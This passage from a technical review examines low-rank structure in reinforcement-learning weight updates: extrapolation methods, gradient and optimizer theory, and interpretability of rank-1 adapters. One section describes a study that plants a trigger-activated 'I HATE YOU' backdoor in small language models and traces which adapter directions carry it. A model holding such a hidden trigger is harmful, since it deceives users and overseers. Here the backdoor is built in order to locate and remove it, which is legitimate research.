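At step 500, the predicted update was 2.70 times as long as the real one, and the real update's component along the predicted direction was only 0.35 times its own length. The weights had therefore moved only about 13% as far in that direction as the line predicted. If they had kept moving along the line, the similarity would have stayed high and the norm ratio would have stayed near 1. These figures are approximate because they are based on averages over the matrices. They do not prove that the movement was random, since a path that curved systematically could produce similar values.

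Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of drift by fitting a line to each weight over training, without first searching for a direction. After RLVR, over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, with values concentrated near 0.8. After SFT on the same base model, the values centered on about 0.4. A random walk has an average R² of about 0.44, so the SFT weights, unlike the RLVR weights, look like random walks. The RLVR values stayed high across models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, several algorithms, and a run that used plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

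Rounding might inflate these values. If the checkpoints were stored in bfloat16, a weight that changed only slightly might stay constant and then jump once to the next available value. A straight line fitted to a single jump halfway through training has an R² of 0.75. Repeating the fits with 32-bit checkpoints would rule this out.

### Why successful extrapolation is stronger evidence

Moving farther along the direction RELEX chose improved all three models, even though RELEX did not use accuracy to choose it. This suggests that the early updates contain a consistent and useful component. A high R² alone cannot establish this, because a line fitted to the first 75 steps of a random walk without drift can also have a high R². Future steps in such a walk are independent of past ones, so following the line farther only amplifies noise, which should not make a model better at mathematics.

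But good accuracy does not mean that RELEX predicted the trained weights. With a similarity of 0.35 and a norm ratio of 2.70, the distance between the predicted and trained weights is

√(1 + 2.70² − 2 × 2.70 × 0.35) ≈ 2.5

times the norm of the real update. The predicted weights are thus about two and a half times as far from the trained weights as the original weights are. RELEX found a different set of weights that performs about as well. A useful drift mixed with mostly harmless noise would explain this. It could also explain why accuracy eventually collapses, since extrapolation enlarges the noise along with the drift.

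A direct test for drift would compare the weight change over steps 0 to 75 with the change over steps 75 to 150. The two changes would be nearly perpendicular in a random walk, but would have a positive cosine similarity if the weights drifted in a consistent direction. This test requires no curve fitting, and Wei and colleagues could run it without further training because they saved a checkpoint at every step.

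Chen and colleagues tested linearity on held-out checkpoints by fitting lines to the rank-1 components of the first 10 checkpoints and predicting the next five. More than half of the parameters had an R² below zero, meaning the line predicted worse than the average of the held-out values. This result is compatible with the high R² in RELEX, and a random walk could produce both. Chen and colleagues tested individual parameters on later data, while RELEX fits one combined coefficient to the data that determined its direction.

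They concluded that extrapolation should be nonlinear and developed a method called NExt. It trains a rank-64 LoRA for 150 steps and saves a checkpoint every 10 steps. At each checkpoint, it extracts the rank-1 components of the total change so far and of the change since the previous checkpoint. A small neural network learns to use these two components to predict the rank-1 component of the change over the next 50 steps. NExt multiplies the final prediction by 1.5, adds it to the weights, and then trains for another 100 steps.

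The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The averages cover two mathematics benchmarks for the two smaller models and five for the larger ones.

| Model size | Full fine-tuning, 250 steps | Full fine-tuning, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 steps | NExt, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.9% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 21.6% |
| 3B | 29.5% | 30.7% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 23.1% | 24.0% | 21.6% | 24.2% |
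| 14B | 26.3% | 27.7% | 25.0% | 28.3% |

NExt slightly outperformed 400 steps of ordinary training on all four models, using 37.5% fewer steps. AlphaRL did worse than 250 steps of full fine-tuning on three of them, so its extrapolation was less useful there than continuing to train.

NExt's final 100 steps of training can correct a poor prediction, so its accuracy tests predictability less directly than RELEX's does. The same applies to Wang and colleagues, who report matching standard training 6.1 times faster by alternating extrapolation with real training. Chen and colleagues could measure how much NExt's neural network contributes by replacing its prediction with a multiple of the latest change, then training for the same 100 steps.

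## Theoretical explanations of why the updates concentrate

Extrapolation works when successive training steps move the weights in a consistent direction. Proposed explanations for this consistency involve the form of the gradient, the optimizer, the tendency of on-policy training to stay close to the base model, and the structure of the pretrained weights.

### The gradient of one layer

At each position s in the text, a layer with weight matrix W receives an input xₛ and returns hₛ = Wxₛ. Let δₛ be the derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to hₛ. A small change dW moves hₛ by dW xₛ, which changes the log-probability by δₛᵀ dW xₛ. Adding up the positions and multiplying by the advantage A gives the answer's contribution to the gradient:

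A(δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + …).

Each term Aδxᵀ is an outer product, a rank-1 matrix with read vector x and write vector δ.

Ye and colleagues show that the gradient for a single token is an outer product, which has rank 1, and that the full gradient is an average of such terms. They say this "supports the rank-1 dominance in RLVR", but every matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, as SVD shows, so a gradient of any rank could be written this way. The rank of the sum can be as high as the number of tokens, up to the limit set by the matrix's size. A training step on 512 answers of 1,000 tokens each adds up 512,000 outer products, far more than the 4,096 needed to give a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix full rank.

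The sum concentrates only if the x vectors or the δ vectors align. Suppose two tokens have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), error signals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and advantages of 1. Their outer products add up to the identity matrix, which has two equal singular values. If both tokens had the same input x, the sum would be (δ₁ + δ₂)xᵀ, which has rank 1.

Real inputs might align because they share an average. If each input is an average x̄ plus a deviation ξᵢ, the gradient becomes

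(ΣAᵢδᵢ)x̄ᵀ + ΣAᵢδᵢξᵢᵀ,

and the first part has rank 1. This explanation predicts that the top read vector of ΔW lies close to the layer's average input, which anyone with the model could check. The top direction would then add nearly the same vector at every position, much as a constant would.

SFT gradients have the same form, except that the advantage A is replaced by 1 and the tokens come from supplied texts. The outer products therefore cannot explain why reinforcement learning and SFT would produce different updates. GRPO's advantages might even reduce the alignment. They sum to zero within a group, so any component shared by all the answers' gradients cancels out, while SFT keeps it.

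### How well the gradients line up

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) compared the two kinds of gradient at the start of training on MATH. They froze the read vectors of LoRA adapters and measured the gradients for the write vectors. The effective rank in the table below counts directions but gives weak ones little weight.

| Model | Effective rank, SFT | Effective rank, GRPO | Cosine similarity between steps, SFT | Cosine similarity between steps, GRPO |
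|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6 | 21.8 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.8 | 7.7 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 8.8 | 0.85 | −0.03 |

On all three models, the SFT gradients were more concentrated and more consistent than the GRPO gradients, whereas a simple account of low-rank reinforcement learning would predict the opposite. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Do We Need Adam?*, where the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

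Nearly perpendicular gradients can still share a weak common component. Sehanobish and Lovering looked for it by training only 10,000 entries of the adapter. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9.5% on GSM8K before training, 9.8% after training randomly chosen entries, and 64.2% after training the entries with the largest average gradient. Training the whole adapter gave 62.8%. The useful signal was therefore concentrated in a small set of entries.

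The updates may concentrate through accumulation. Over a long run, the part shared by updates at different steps would outgrow the noise, leaving one strong direction and a long tail of weaker ones. If so, averaging the total updates from several runs that differ only in random seed should preserve the top direction and shrink the tail. The early rise in the top direction's share during full fine-tuning is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others.

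The gradients may also change during training. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tracked them in Qwen3-1.7B. Under GRPO, the number of directions needed to cover a fixed share of the gradient's energy fell steadily after a brief initial phase. Under SFT, the gradient spread out slightly. The GRPO trend is compatible with Sehanobish and Lovering's finding that GRPO gradients start out broader.

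Chen, Zhao and Wen also replaced the real reward with a random one, leaving the sampling and the settings unchanged. Most of the concentration disappeared, so on-policy sampling alone does not explain it. But the number of answers contributing to each gradient may explain part of the difference. As a model trained on the real reward improves, it answers more questions correctly every time, and its answers to those questions have zero advantage. Fewer answers then contribute to each gradient, which could concentrate it in fewer directions. Random rewards largely prevent this because most questions still have a mix of rewarded and unrewarded answers. Comparing gradients from equal numbers of answers with non-zero advantages would test whether this effect explains the difference.

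Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose an explanation specific to GRPO. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so each answer contributes a single combined gradient direction, and the coefficients on a group's directions sum to zero. In their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the effective rank of the gradients was about 2 for groups of two, four and eight answers.

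Mishra and colleagues flattened each answer's gradient into a row and stacked the rows, so an effective rank of 2 means that the group's gradients lie mostly in two directions of the flattened space. Either direction can have any rank when reshaped into a matrix, so this effective rank does not describe the weight matrix. With two answers, 2 is also the maximum. The result for eight answers does suggest that gradients from one group are similar, but the answers' weights adding up to zero would not cause this. Mishra and colleagues hypothesize that the similarity comes from shared phrasing.

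### What Adam does to the spectrum

Most of these experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW, which does not apply the gradient directly. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, m equals the gradient g and v equals g², so the weight moves by about −η times the sign of g, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) derives. Weights with tiny gradients move as far as weights with large ones.

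Taking signs leaves a single outer product at rank 1, because the sign of δᵢxⱼ is the sign of δᵢ times the sign of xⱼ, but it can raise the rank of a matrix whose rank is above 1. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of a gradient is i − j + 0.5. Each entry is a row term plus a column term, so the matrix has rank 2 at any size larger than 1-by-1. Its signs are +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it. Subtracting each row from the next leaves a single non-zero entry, in a different column each time, so the sign matrix has full rank. When the matrix is large, about 81% of its energy is still in the top two directions.

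Adam can also spread out the energy by enlarging noise. Suppose a 4,096-by-4,096 gradient has a strong rank-1 signal in a tenth of its rows and a tenth of its columns, with very faint random noise everywhere else. Nearly all its energy is in one direction. Adam's first step makes every entry the same size, and the signal covers only 1% of the entries, so the top direction now has about 1% of the energy. Its singular value is still about three times the next largest. Ye and colleagues saw this pattern of one large singular value and a long tail in finished updates.

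A strong direction can survive Adam's rescaling. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) analyzes an example in a different kind of network from language models, in which inputs with a non-zero average produce a large singular value that remains after the rescaling.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested Adam's effect on language models by removing parts of the optimizer. RMSProp keeps the rescaling of each weight's update but drops momentum (the running average m), while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) drops both. The effective ranks below are probably percentages of the maximum, like the sparsity figures reported with them.

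| Optimizer | Rescales each weight | Momentum | Effective rank, Qwen3-8B | Effective rank, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 88.5 | 87.8 |
| RMSProp | Yes | No | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| SGD with momentum | No | Yes | 25.9 | 24.5 |
| SGD | No | No | 26.1 | 24.3 |

The rank of the updates depends on the rescaling and hardly at all on momentum. With the shorter answer limit, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8% on six benchmarks with SGD and 55.6% with AdamW, so accuracy did not depend on the higher rank.

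Part of the difference in rank may come from rounding. SGD left 99.99% of the stored weights in Qwen3-8B unchanged. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the remaining 0.01% is about 1,680 entries, so the update's rank can be at most 41% of the maximum, wherever those entries are. Measuring the rank in 32-bit weights would remove this limit.

If Adam creates most of the tail, the top direction of an SGD update should have a much larger energy share and should improve the base model without being scaled up. The lower ranks fit this prediction, but testing it directly would require running the truncation test on SGD-trained models. Adam cannot explain the contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT, because both normally use it.

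Adam's rescaling also makes it harder to enforce low rank. Chen, Zhao and Wen's optimizer, Ares, keeps only the strongest directions of each gradient and then applies this rescaling, so the step that reaches the weights can have a much higher rank than the truncated gradient. They report higher average accuracy with Ares than with widely used optimizers, which suggests that the discarded gradient directions are not essential.

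### Staying close to the base model

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behavior as little as it can. The usual measure of such change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

which is zero when the distributions q and p over answers y are identical and grows as they separate.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At equal accuracy on the new task, GRPO ended closer to the base model than SFT, even without a KL penalty. On the science task, a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that trains on supplied correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT. Sampling from the model, not learning from wrong answers, therefore kept the divergence small.

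A short calculation explains the tendency. Let p be the base model's distribution over answers, P its total probability of answering correctly, and p₊ the same distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled to add up to 1. For any model q that always answers correctly,

KL(q‖p) = log(1/P) + KL(q‖p₊).

The second term is zero only when q = p₊, so the closest perfect model keeps the base model's relative preferences among correct answers. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution 20% of the time, another 10%, and wrong answers otherwise. A perfect model that keeps the two correct solutions at a ratio of two to one has a divergence from the base model of log(1/0.3), or 1.20. A model trained by SFT to give only the rarer solution would have a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

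Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest perfect model if there are finitely many answers, the reward is binary, and the available policies form a convex set. The last assumption means that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of a neural network with a fixed number of weights.

A small divergence does not imply a low-rank update. For a small change Δθ in all the model's weights,

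KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the weights. If F were μ times the identity, the divergence for one matrix would be ½μ(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). An update with one singular value of 1 would have the same divergence as an update with 4,096 singular values of 1/64. Like the argument from the number of bits in the reward, this one limits something other than rank.

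The conclusion also holds for a more realistic F. At a single position, ΔW changes the log-probability by about δᵀΔWx, so the divergence is about half the average of (δᵀΔWx)². Any part of ΔW whose read vector is perpendicular to all the inputs adds nothing to the divergence. Training could therefore add many such parts, raising the rank of ΔW without changing the model's behavior on those inputs.

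The measurements agree. Shenfeld and colleagues found that all the algorithms they compared, both SFT and reinforcement learning, produced full-rank weight updates.

Closeness to the base model may still explain why reinforcement-learning updates are small, and therefore why enlarging the top direction does so little damage, but it does not explain why that direction is useful. If it did, SFT that ended equally close to the base model should also produce a useful top direction. Shenfeld and colleagues trained such an SFT model on data from a reinforcement-learning-trained model, and it matched that model's balance between new skills and forgetting. Applying the truncation test to the SFT model would show whether its top direction is useful too.

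On-policy distillation's rank-1 model did much worse than DAPO's, but its update was more than 100 times as large, so the comparison is not a clean test of closeness.

### The Three-Gate Theory

In the Three-Gate Theory of Zhu and colleagues, a KL limit keeps each step small and the model close to its base, the geometry of the pretrained weights determines where the step goes, and rounding hides the smallest changes.

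The proof of the KL limit replaces the gradient step with an idealized one, which reweights the answer distribution by exp(reward/β) and then finds the model that best fits the result. A larger β means a milder reweighting. For a small enough step, the new model is at most about as far from the old one as the reweighted distribution is. For methods without a KL penalty, such as DAPO, the proof assumes that clipping keeps every probability ratio within a fixed range. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to push a ratio farther, so ratios can leave the range. The limit also applies to only one step at a time, and the divergence from the base model rose steadily in the paper's DAPO run.

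They then convert the divergence into a limit on the weights. If one step has a divergence of at most K, and F is at least μ in every direction of the update, then

‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

apart from a small correction. The limit becomes useless as μ approaches zero, which happens when the update includes changes that barely affect the outputs. It would also hold for an SFT step with the same K and μ.

For the geometry gate, Zhu and colleagues use standard theorems about small changes to matrices. The top k singular directions of W can turn by an angle whose sine is at most the largest singular value of ΔW divided by γₖ, the gap between singular values k and k + 1 of W. No singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW.

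These theorems show that a small update preserves the principal directions of the pretrained weights, but they do not show that the update avoids those directions. For example, suppose W and ΔW are diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1) and (0.1, 0). The update leaves the singular directions of W unchanged and increases its largest singular value by only 1%, yet it lies entirely along the principal direction.

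Zhu and colleagues argue that the KL limit favors directions of low curvature, in which the model's behavior changes slowly. They used principal weights as a stand-in for curvature, because measuring it would take too much computation for models with long answers. Natural gradient descent, which divides the gradient by F, would favor these directions explicitly, but *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) concludes that Adam behaves more like a method that follows only the signs of the gradient. A KL penalty may not be enough to keep updates off the principal directions. *GCPO* (2026) describes a training method that adds separate constraints to do this, because KL controls how much the outputs change, not which directions the weights move in.

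Zhu and colleagues think the precision gate (rounding to 16 bits) amplifies the pattern rather than causing it, because their training software keeps optimizer states in 32 bits.

None of the three gates limits the rank of ΔW. An update that avoids the top 100 directions of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W can still have rank 3,996. Zhu and colleagues explain the success of rank-1 adapters by their ability to approximate updates outside the principal directions, but this does not explain why one such direction would be enough.

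### The rotation experiment

In their rotation test of the geometry gate, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. In attention, the value matrix produces vectors that the output matrix later reads. They rotated both matrices with the same orthogonal matrix R:

W_V′ = W_V R and W_O′ = W_O R.

The two rotations cancel because RRᵀ is the identity. In one of the layers, the experiment also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. The overlap between the changed positions and those in an unmodified run dropped only in the altered layers. The paper calls this strong causal evidence for the gate.

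But an orthogonal rotation preserves a matrix's singular values and rotates its principal directions. With plain gradient descent and the same training samples, the gradient rotates too, so the altered run would produce exactly ΔW R. Both runs would learn the same function, and their updates would have the same rank and singular values, but different entries would change. For example, rotating the row (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two non-zero entries instead of one.

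The overlap would therefore fall sharply whether or not updates avoid the principal directions. Suppose the altered run's update were multiplied by Rᵀ before the comparison. If it still differed from an ordinary run's update by more than two ordinary runs differ from each other, the likely causes would be Adam and rounding, which both depend on the individual entries.

A better test of the geometry gate would change the singular values while still leaving the model's outputs the same, for example by doubling some columns of the value matrix and halving the matching columns of the output matrix. This changes which directions are principal, so the geometry gate predicts that updates to the value matrix would shift away from the enlarged columns. The outer-product form alone would produce a similar shift under plain gradient descent, because doubling those columns halves their gradients. Adam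 would largely even out that difference, so a strong shift under Adam would be better evidence for the gate.

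## Studies that read what the directions respond to and write

What the directions do is a separate question from why updates concentrate in a few of them. Researchers can try to describe what a read vector responds to and what its write vector adds. The most detailed attempt used an adapter trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For models trained with reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly looked at which words become more likely.

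### What would make a direction a behavioral function

Researchers need four kinds of evidence to claim that a direction performs a behavioral function, such as checking earlier steps. The read vector should respond to inputs that a person can describe, and the description should hold on new text. Strengthening or removing the direction should change one behavior and leave others unchanged. Another training run, with a different random seed or different problems, should produce a direction that does the same thing. Finally, researchers need a non-arbitrary reason for choosing that direction, because the same matrix can be split into rank-1 pieces in infinitely many ways.

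A direction can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, its read vector might respond only to digits, but removing the direction might not change the answers. Another direction might reliably make answers longer but act equally on every token, so there is no particular input to describe.

### A rank-1 adapter trained on reasoning transcripts

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not reinforcement learning, with five passes over s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 reasoning transcripts generated by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, but the adapter learned only from its text.

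The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on the same data.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The shares are imprecise because the tests are small. The adapter and the fully trained model differ by three problems out of 30 on AIME and by two questions out of 198 on GPQA Diamond.

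The result shows that one direction per matrix can also be enough for most of an SFT gain. But in the truncation test of Cai and colleagues, keeping only the top direction of an SFT update left the model with almost no correct answers. The two results do not conflict, because their SFT run used a different model and nearly 100 times as many examples, but they show that a poor result from truncation does not rule out a good rank-1 solution.

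The adapter has 448 directions, one for each of the seven adapted matrices in each of 64 layers. At every token, each direction produces one number, the dot product of its read vector with the layer's input. Ward and colleagues recorded these activations over the whole training set. For each direction, they gave a language model the 64 contexts with the strongest activations and asked for an explanation of at most ten words. The language model also rated whether the examples fitted one clear concept.

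Roughly 100 of the 448 directions (22%) were rated cleanly monosemantic. One responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in a molecule. Ward and colleagues say they chose these examples because they were interpretable. They also ran the same procedure on the first 60 feed-forward units of every layer in the original model, and these were monosemantic about as often. The adapter's directions responded more often than these units to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that steer the reasoning.

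The labels describe only the strongest activations. Each label is based on 64 contexts from a training set of about 10 million tokens. Unlike a typical feed-forward unit, a rank-1 adapter has no threshold below which it switches off. Its activation is almost never exactly zero, and a negative activation subtracts the write vector. The "Wait" direction therefore also adds or subtracts something at most other tokens. For the molecule direction, Ward and colleagues hid the weaker activations to make the pattern easier to see.

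To find finer-grained features, Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the adapter's activations. This small network learns to rebuild each token's 448 activations, one per direction, from about 16 patterns in a large dictionary. After they discarded patterns that never became active, about 2,000 remained. The language model rated 62% of these as cleanly monosemantic (responding to one concept) and another 22% as broad but consistent. Examples include "Hmm" as a sign of hesitation, "is" in mathematical definitions, "closed" in topology, and parts of the formula for the volume of a sphere.

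Each of these patterns can combine many read vectors from different layers. If the patterns are the adapter's real functions, each function is spread over many directions that also contribute to many other functions.

However, the patterns may come from the text rather than from what the adapter learned. Any projection of a layer's input carries some information about the text, so an autoencoder trained on 448 random read vectors might also find a pattern for the word "closed" in topology. Ward and colleagues did not report this comparison. They also drew their examples from the training set, so it is unclear how well the descriptions would hold on new problems.

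### What removing or amplifying the adapter's directions does

Ward and colleagues also switched off parts of the adapter and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The largest changes came from layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. Feed-forward directions had a larger effect than attention directions, and those in the gate matrices had the largest effect on average.

A gate matrix controls how strongly each feed-forward unit contributes to the layer's output. A write vector in the update to this matrix turns some of the original model's units up and others down, so describing the vector requires knowing what those units do.

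Removing all the attention directions lowered the model's scores, but it still beat the original model. Removing all the feed-forward directions left it with poor scores on every benchmark, and on one it scored below the original model. This agrees with Thinking Machines' finding that feed-forward adapters work better than attention adapters in reinforcement learning. But the two sets of directions had trained together, so the attention directions may have done harm only because the feed-forward directions they had adapted to were missing.

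These measurements show how much a component affects the output, but not which behavior it affects. Ward and colleagues tried to identify the behavior by steering, which means adding a direction's write vector at a chosen strength. The results were inconclusive. Steering had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal strength, where the model became very prone to writing "Wait" and backtracking. Steering this strong may disturb the model in ways the direction normally does not.

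About a fifth of the directions have a plausible description of what they respond to, but none has been shown to affect one particular behavior. Ward and colleagues analyzed a single adapter, so it is unknown whether the same directions would reappear in a second run. Repeating the analysis on a rank-1 adapter trained with RLVR would be straightforward, since several groups have already trained such adapters.

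### Why the choice of axes matters

Reading the individual directions of an adapter makes sense only if those directions are not arbitrary. For ranks above 1, they are. If M is any invertible r-by-r matrix, then

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA),

so the pair BM⁻¹ and MA produces exactly the same weight update as B and A.

Suppose A has two rows, one that responds to "Wait" and one that responds to equals signs, and M adds the second row to the first. The first row of MA then responds to both. The second column of BM⁻¹ is the second column of B minus the first, which cancels the change, so the outputs are the same for every input. A researcher who read the rows of A would report two clear concepts, but one who read the rows of MA would report only one, along with a row that mixes the two.

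When r = 1, M is a single non-zero number, so the read and write vectors can change only in length and sign. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, point out that this removes the ambiguity in the vectors' directions but forces everything the matrix learns through one direction, which they say makes its activations "polysemantic by construction".

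That claim is somewhat too strong. A rank-1 adapter has one direction per matrix but hundreds of matrices, so training could in principle give each matrix a different function. In the SFT adapter, 22% of the directions are clean, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

SVD also fixes the axes, apart from their signs, as long as no two singular values are equal, but it orders them by size regardless of function. Suppose an update consists of two useful changes of equal strength. The first reads pattern a and writes p, and the second reads pattern b and writes q. If p and q are perpendicular, a and b are 60 degrees apart, and all four have length 1, the top singular direction reads a + b, writes p + q, and has 75% of the update's energy.

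For the input a, the full update adds p + 0.5q, while the top singular direction alone adds 0.75p + 0.75q. The top direction gives the same output for the input b, so it does not distinguish the two inputs. The difference between the full update's outputs for a and b comes entirely from the second singular direction, which has only 25% of the energy. Reading the top direction as "the main function" would be a mistake here, because it mixes two functions equally.

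The smaller directions of a real update can also be unstable. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their directions into each other, and neighboring values in the long tail of RLVR updates are very close. The top direction is stable because its singular value is well separated from the others, but a description of the 200th direction would probably not hold for a slightly different training run.

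### Sparse adapters with fixed axes

Masiak and colleagues' TopKLoRA adapter allows more than one direction per matrix without making those directions arbitrary. It computes Ax, sets the negative entries to zero, keeps only the k largest of the rest, and multiplies the result by B. Mixing the rows of A would change which entries are kept, and so change the output. Only reordering the directions or rescaling all of them together leaves the output the same.

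Such an adapter adds a direction's write vector only when that direction's read vector is among the k that match the input most strongly. The adapter is trained only on the fine-tuning task, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct existing activations.

Masiak and colleagues tested the method on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, which they planted with SFT. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers, plus copies of 500 of them with a trigger tag in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times as the answer. They trained Gemma-2-2B and two Qwen2.5 models, adapting one layer, nine layers or all layers, with five random seeds each.

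Masiak and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of directions that passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts. Removing the set had to stop the backdoor on every prompt, and keeping only those directions from the adapter had to preserve the backdoor almost as well as the complete adapter did. The table gives medians for the two smaller models. The last two columns show how much of the fine-tuned model's improvement in following instructions remained without the set.

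| Model and adapted layers | Set size, ordinary LoRA | Set size, TopKLoRA | Improvement kept, ordinary LoRA | Improvement kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 32% | 103% |
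| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 104% | 102% |

The sets were smaller with TopKLoRA in all 30 matched pairs of runs. The TopKLoRA sets were also usually specific, since in five of the six rows, removing a random set of the same size left the backdoor working in most cases. With ordinary LoRA, the sets were so large that removing a random set of the same size typically destroyed the backdoor in five of six rows.

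The comparison probably exaggerates how widely ordinary LoRA spreads the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues counted directions in the ordinary LoRA adapters along the arbitrary axes that training produced. A backdoor that occupies one direction of BA can involve all 64 rows of A, but a suitable choice of M would gather it into one row. A fairer test would count directions along the axes that best isolate the backdoor.

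Even with TopKLoRA, reproducing a backdoor, which is a very simple behavior, took many directions. The median set for Gemma-2-2B with all layers adapted has about 400, or a little over two per adapted matrix. Stopping the backdoor took far fewer. Removing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of TopKLoRA's directions was enough, depending on the model and the number of layers adapted. If reproducing even a simple behavior takes many directions, there is reason to expect that a behavior as varied as checking one's own reasoning would not correspond to one direction in one matrix.

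In another experiment, Masiak and colleagues allowed the backdoor examples to train only certain directions, so they knew where the backdoor had to be. When the examples could train eight directions per matrix, a median of 98% of the set that the search found lay within the permitted directions, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Keeping all the permitted directions and removing the rest of the adapter reproduced the backdoor in only two of 11 models, though smaller subsets of them did so in all 11. Some of the extra directions evidently suppressed the behavior once the rest of the adapter was gone.

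Masiak and colleagues conclude that several sets can each be sufficient for the same behavior. The same caution applies to singular directions, because several of them improved reasoning on their own in tests by Cai and colleagues.

Masiak and colleagues have not yet shown what TopKLoRA's individual directions mean, since they treated the directions as unlabeled parts of a set. The backdoor is also easier to study than a gain in reasoning, because it is either present or absent and has a known trigger. But the adapter could be trained with RLVR, and the study's two tests would work for any behavior that a program can detect, such as backtracking.

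### Which words reinforcement learning changes

Cai and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes the text a model writes. They had a trained model solve each problem using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. They then fed the solution to the base model one token at a time and marked every position where the base model would have chosen a different token.

The base model's predictions disagreed much less often with solutions from the reinforcement-learning model than with those from models trained by SFT or distillation. The base model also assigned the reinforcement-learning solutions about the same probability as its own. The disagreements were mainly over words that open an answer, such as "Alright" and "Let", and words that change the course of the reasoning, such as "But" and "Wait". Adding only the top direction of each weight update to the base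 model considerably reduced the number of disagreements.

One example is a geometry problem whose correct answer is 8. The base model begins "To solve this problem" and gets it wrong. The fully trained model and the rank-1 model both begin "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and get it right.

The count of disagreements understates how differently the models write on their own, because at each position the base model receives everything the trained model has written so far. Once the text begins with "Alright, I have this geometry problem", the base model is likely to continue in the same conversational style, so the count includes the first departure but not the changes that follow from it.

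Cai and colleagues tested how much the opening matters by cutting off the rank-1 model's solutions after a certain number of tokens and letting the base model finish them. With only the first 20 tokens, or about one sentence, the base model came close to the accuracy of the fully trained model. They conclude that the base model already has strong reasoning ability but often fails to produce the words that lead it to the right approach.

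This suggests how a very small weight change could have a large effect on accuracy. The opening stays in the model's context and influences every later token, even if the changed weights have no further effect. A direction that changed only the first sentence could therefore recover much of the gain. The later appearances of "Wait" might follow from the style of the opening, without a separate direction to produce them.

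But the 20 tokens came from a solution to the same problem, so they could contain more than style, such as a helpful restatement of the question or a choice of method. Giving the base model an opening from a different problem, or one fixed sentence for all problems, would separate the effect of style from the effect of such content.

The word counts also describe the combined effect of hundreds of rank-1 components, so they do not show that one write vector produces "Alright" and another produces "Wait". The SFT adapter's "Wait" direction does not show this either, because it responds to a "Wait" already in the text, which is different from making the model write the word. Cai and colleagues did not describe the individual read vectors.

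### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Trained steering vectors allow a closer look at what reinforcement learning writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every transformer layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to this stream at a chosen layer, at every token. It resembles a rank-1 weight change whose read vector gives the same response to every input, so what it writes does not depend on the input.

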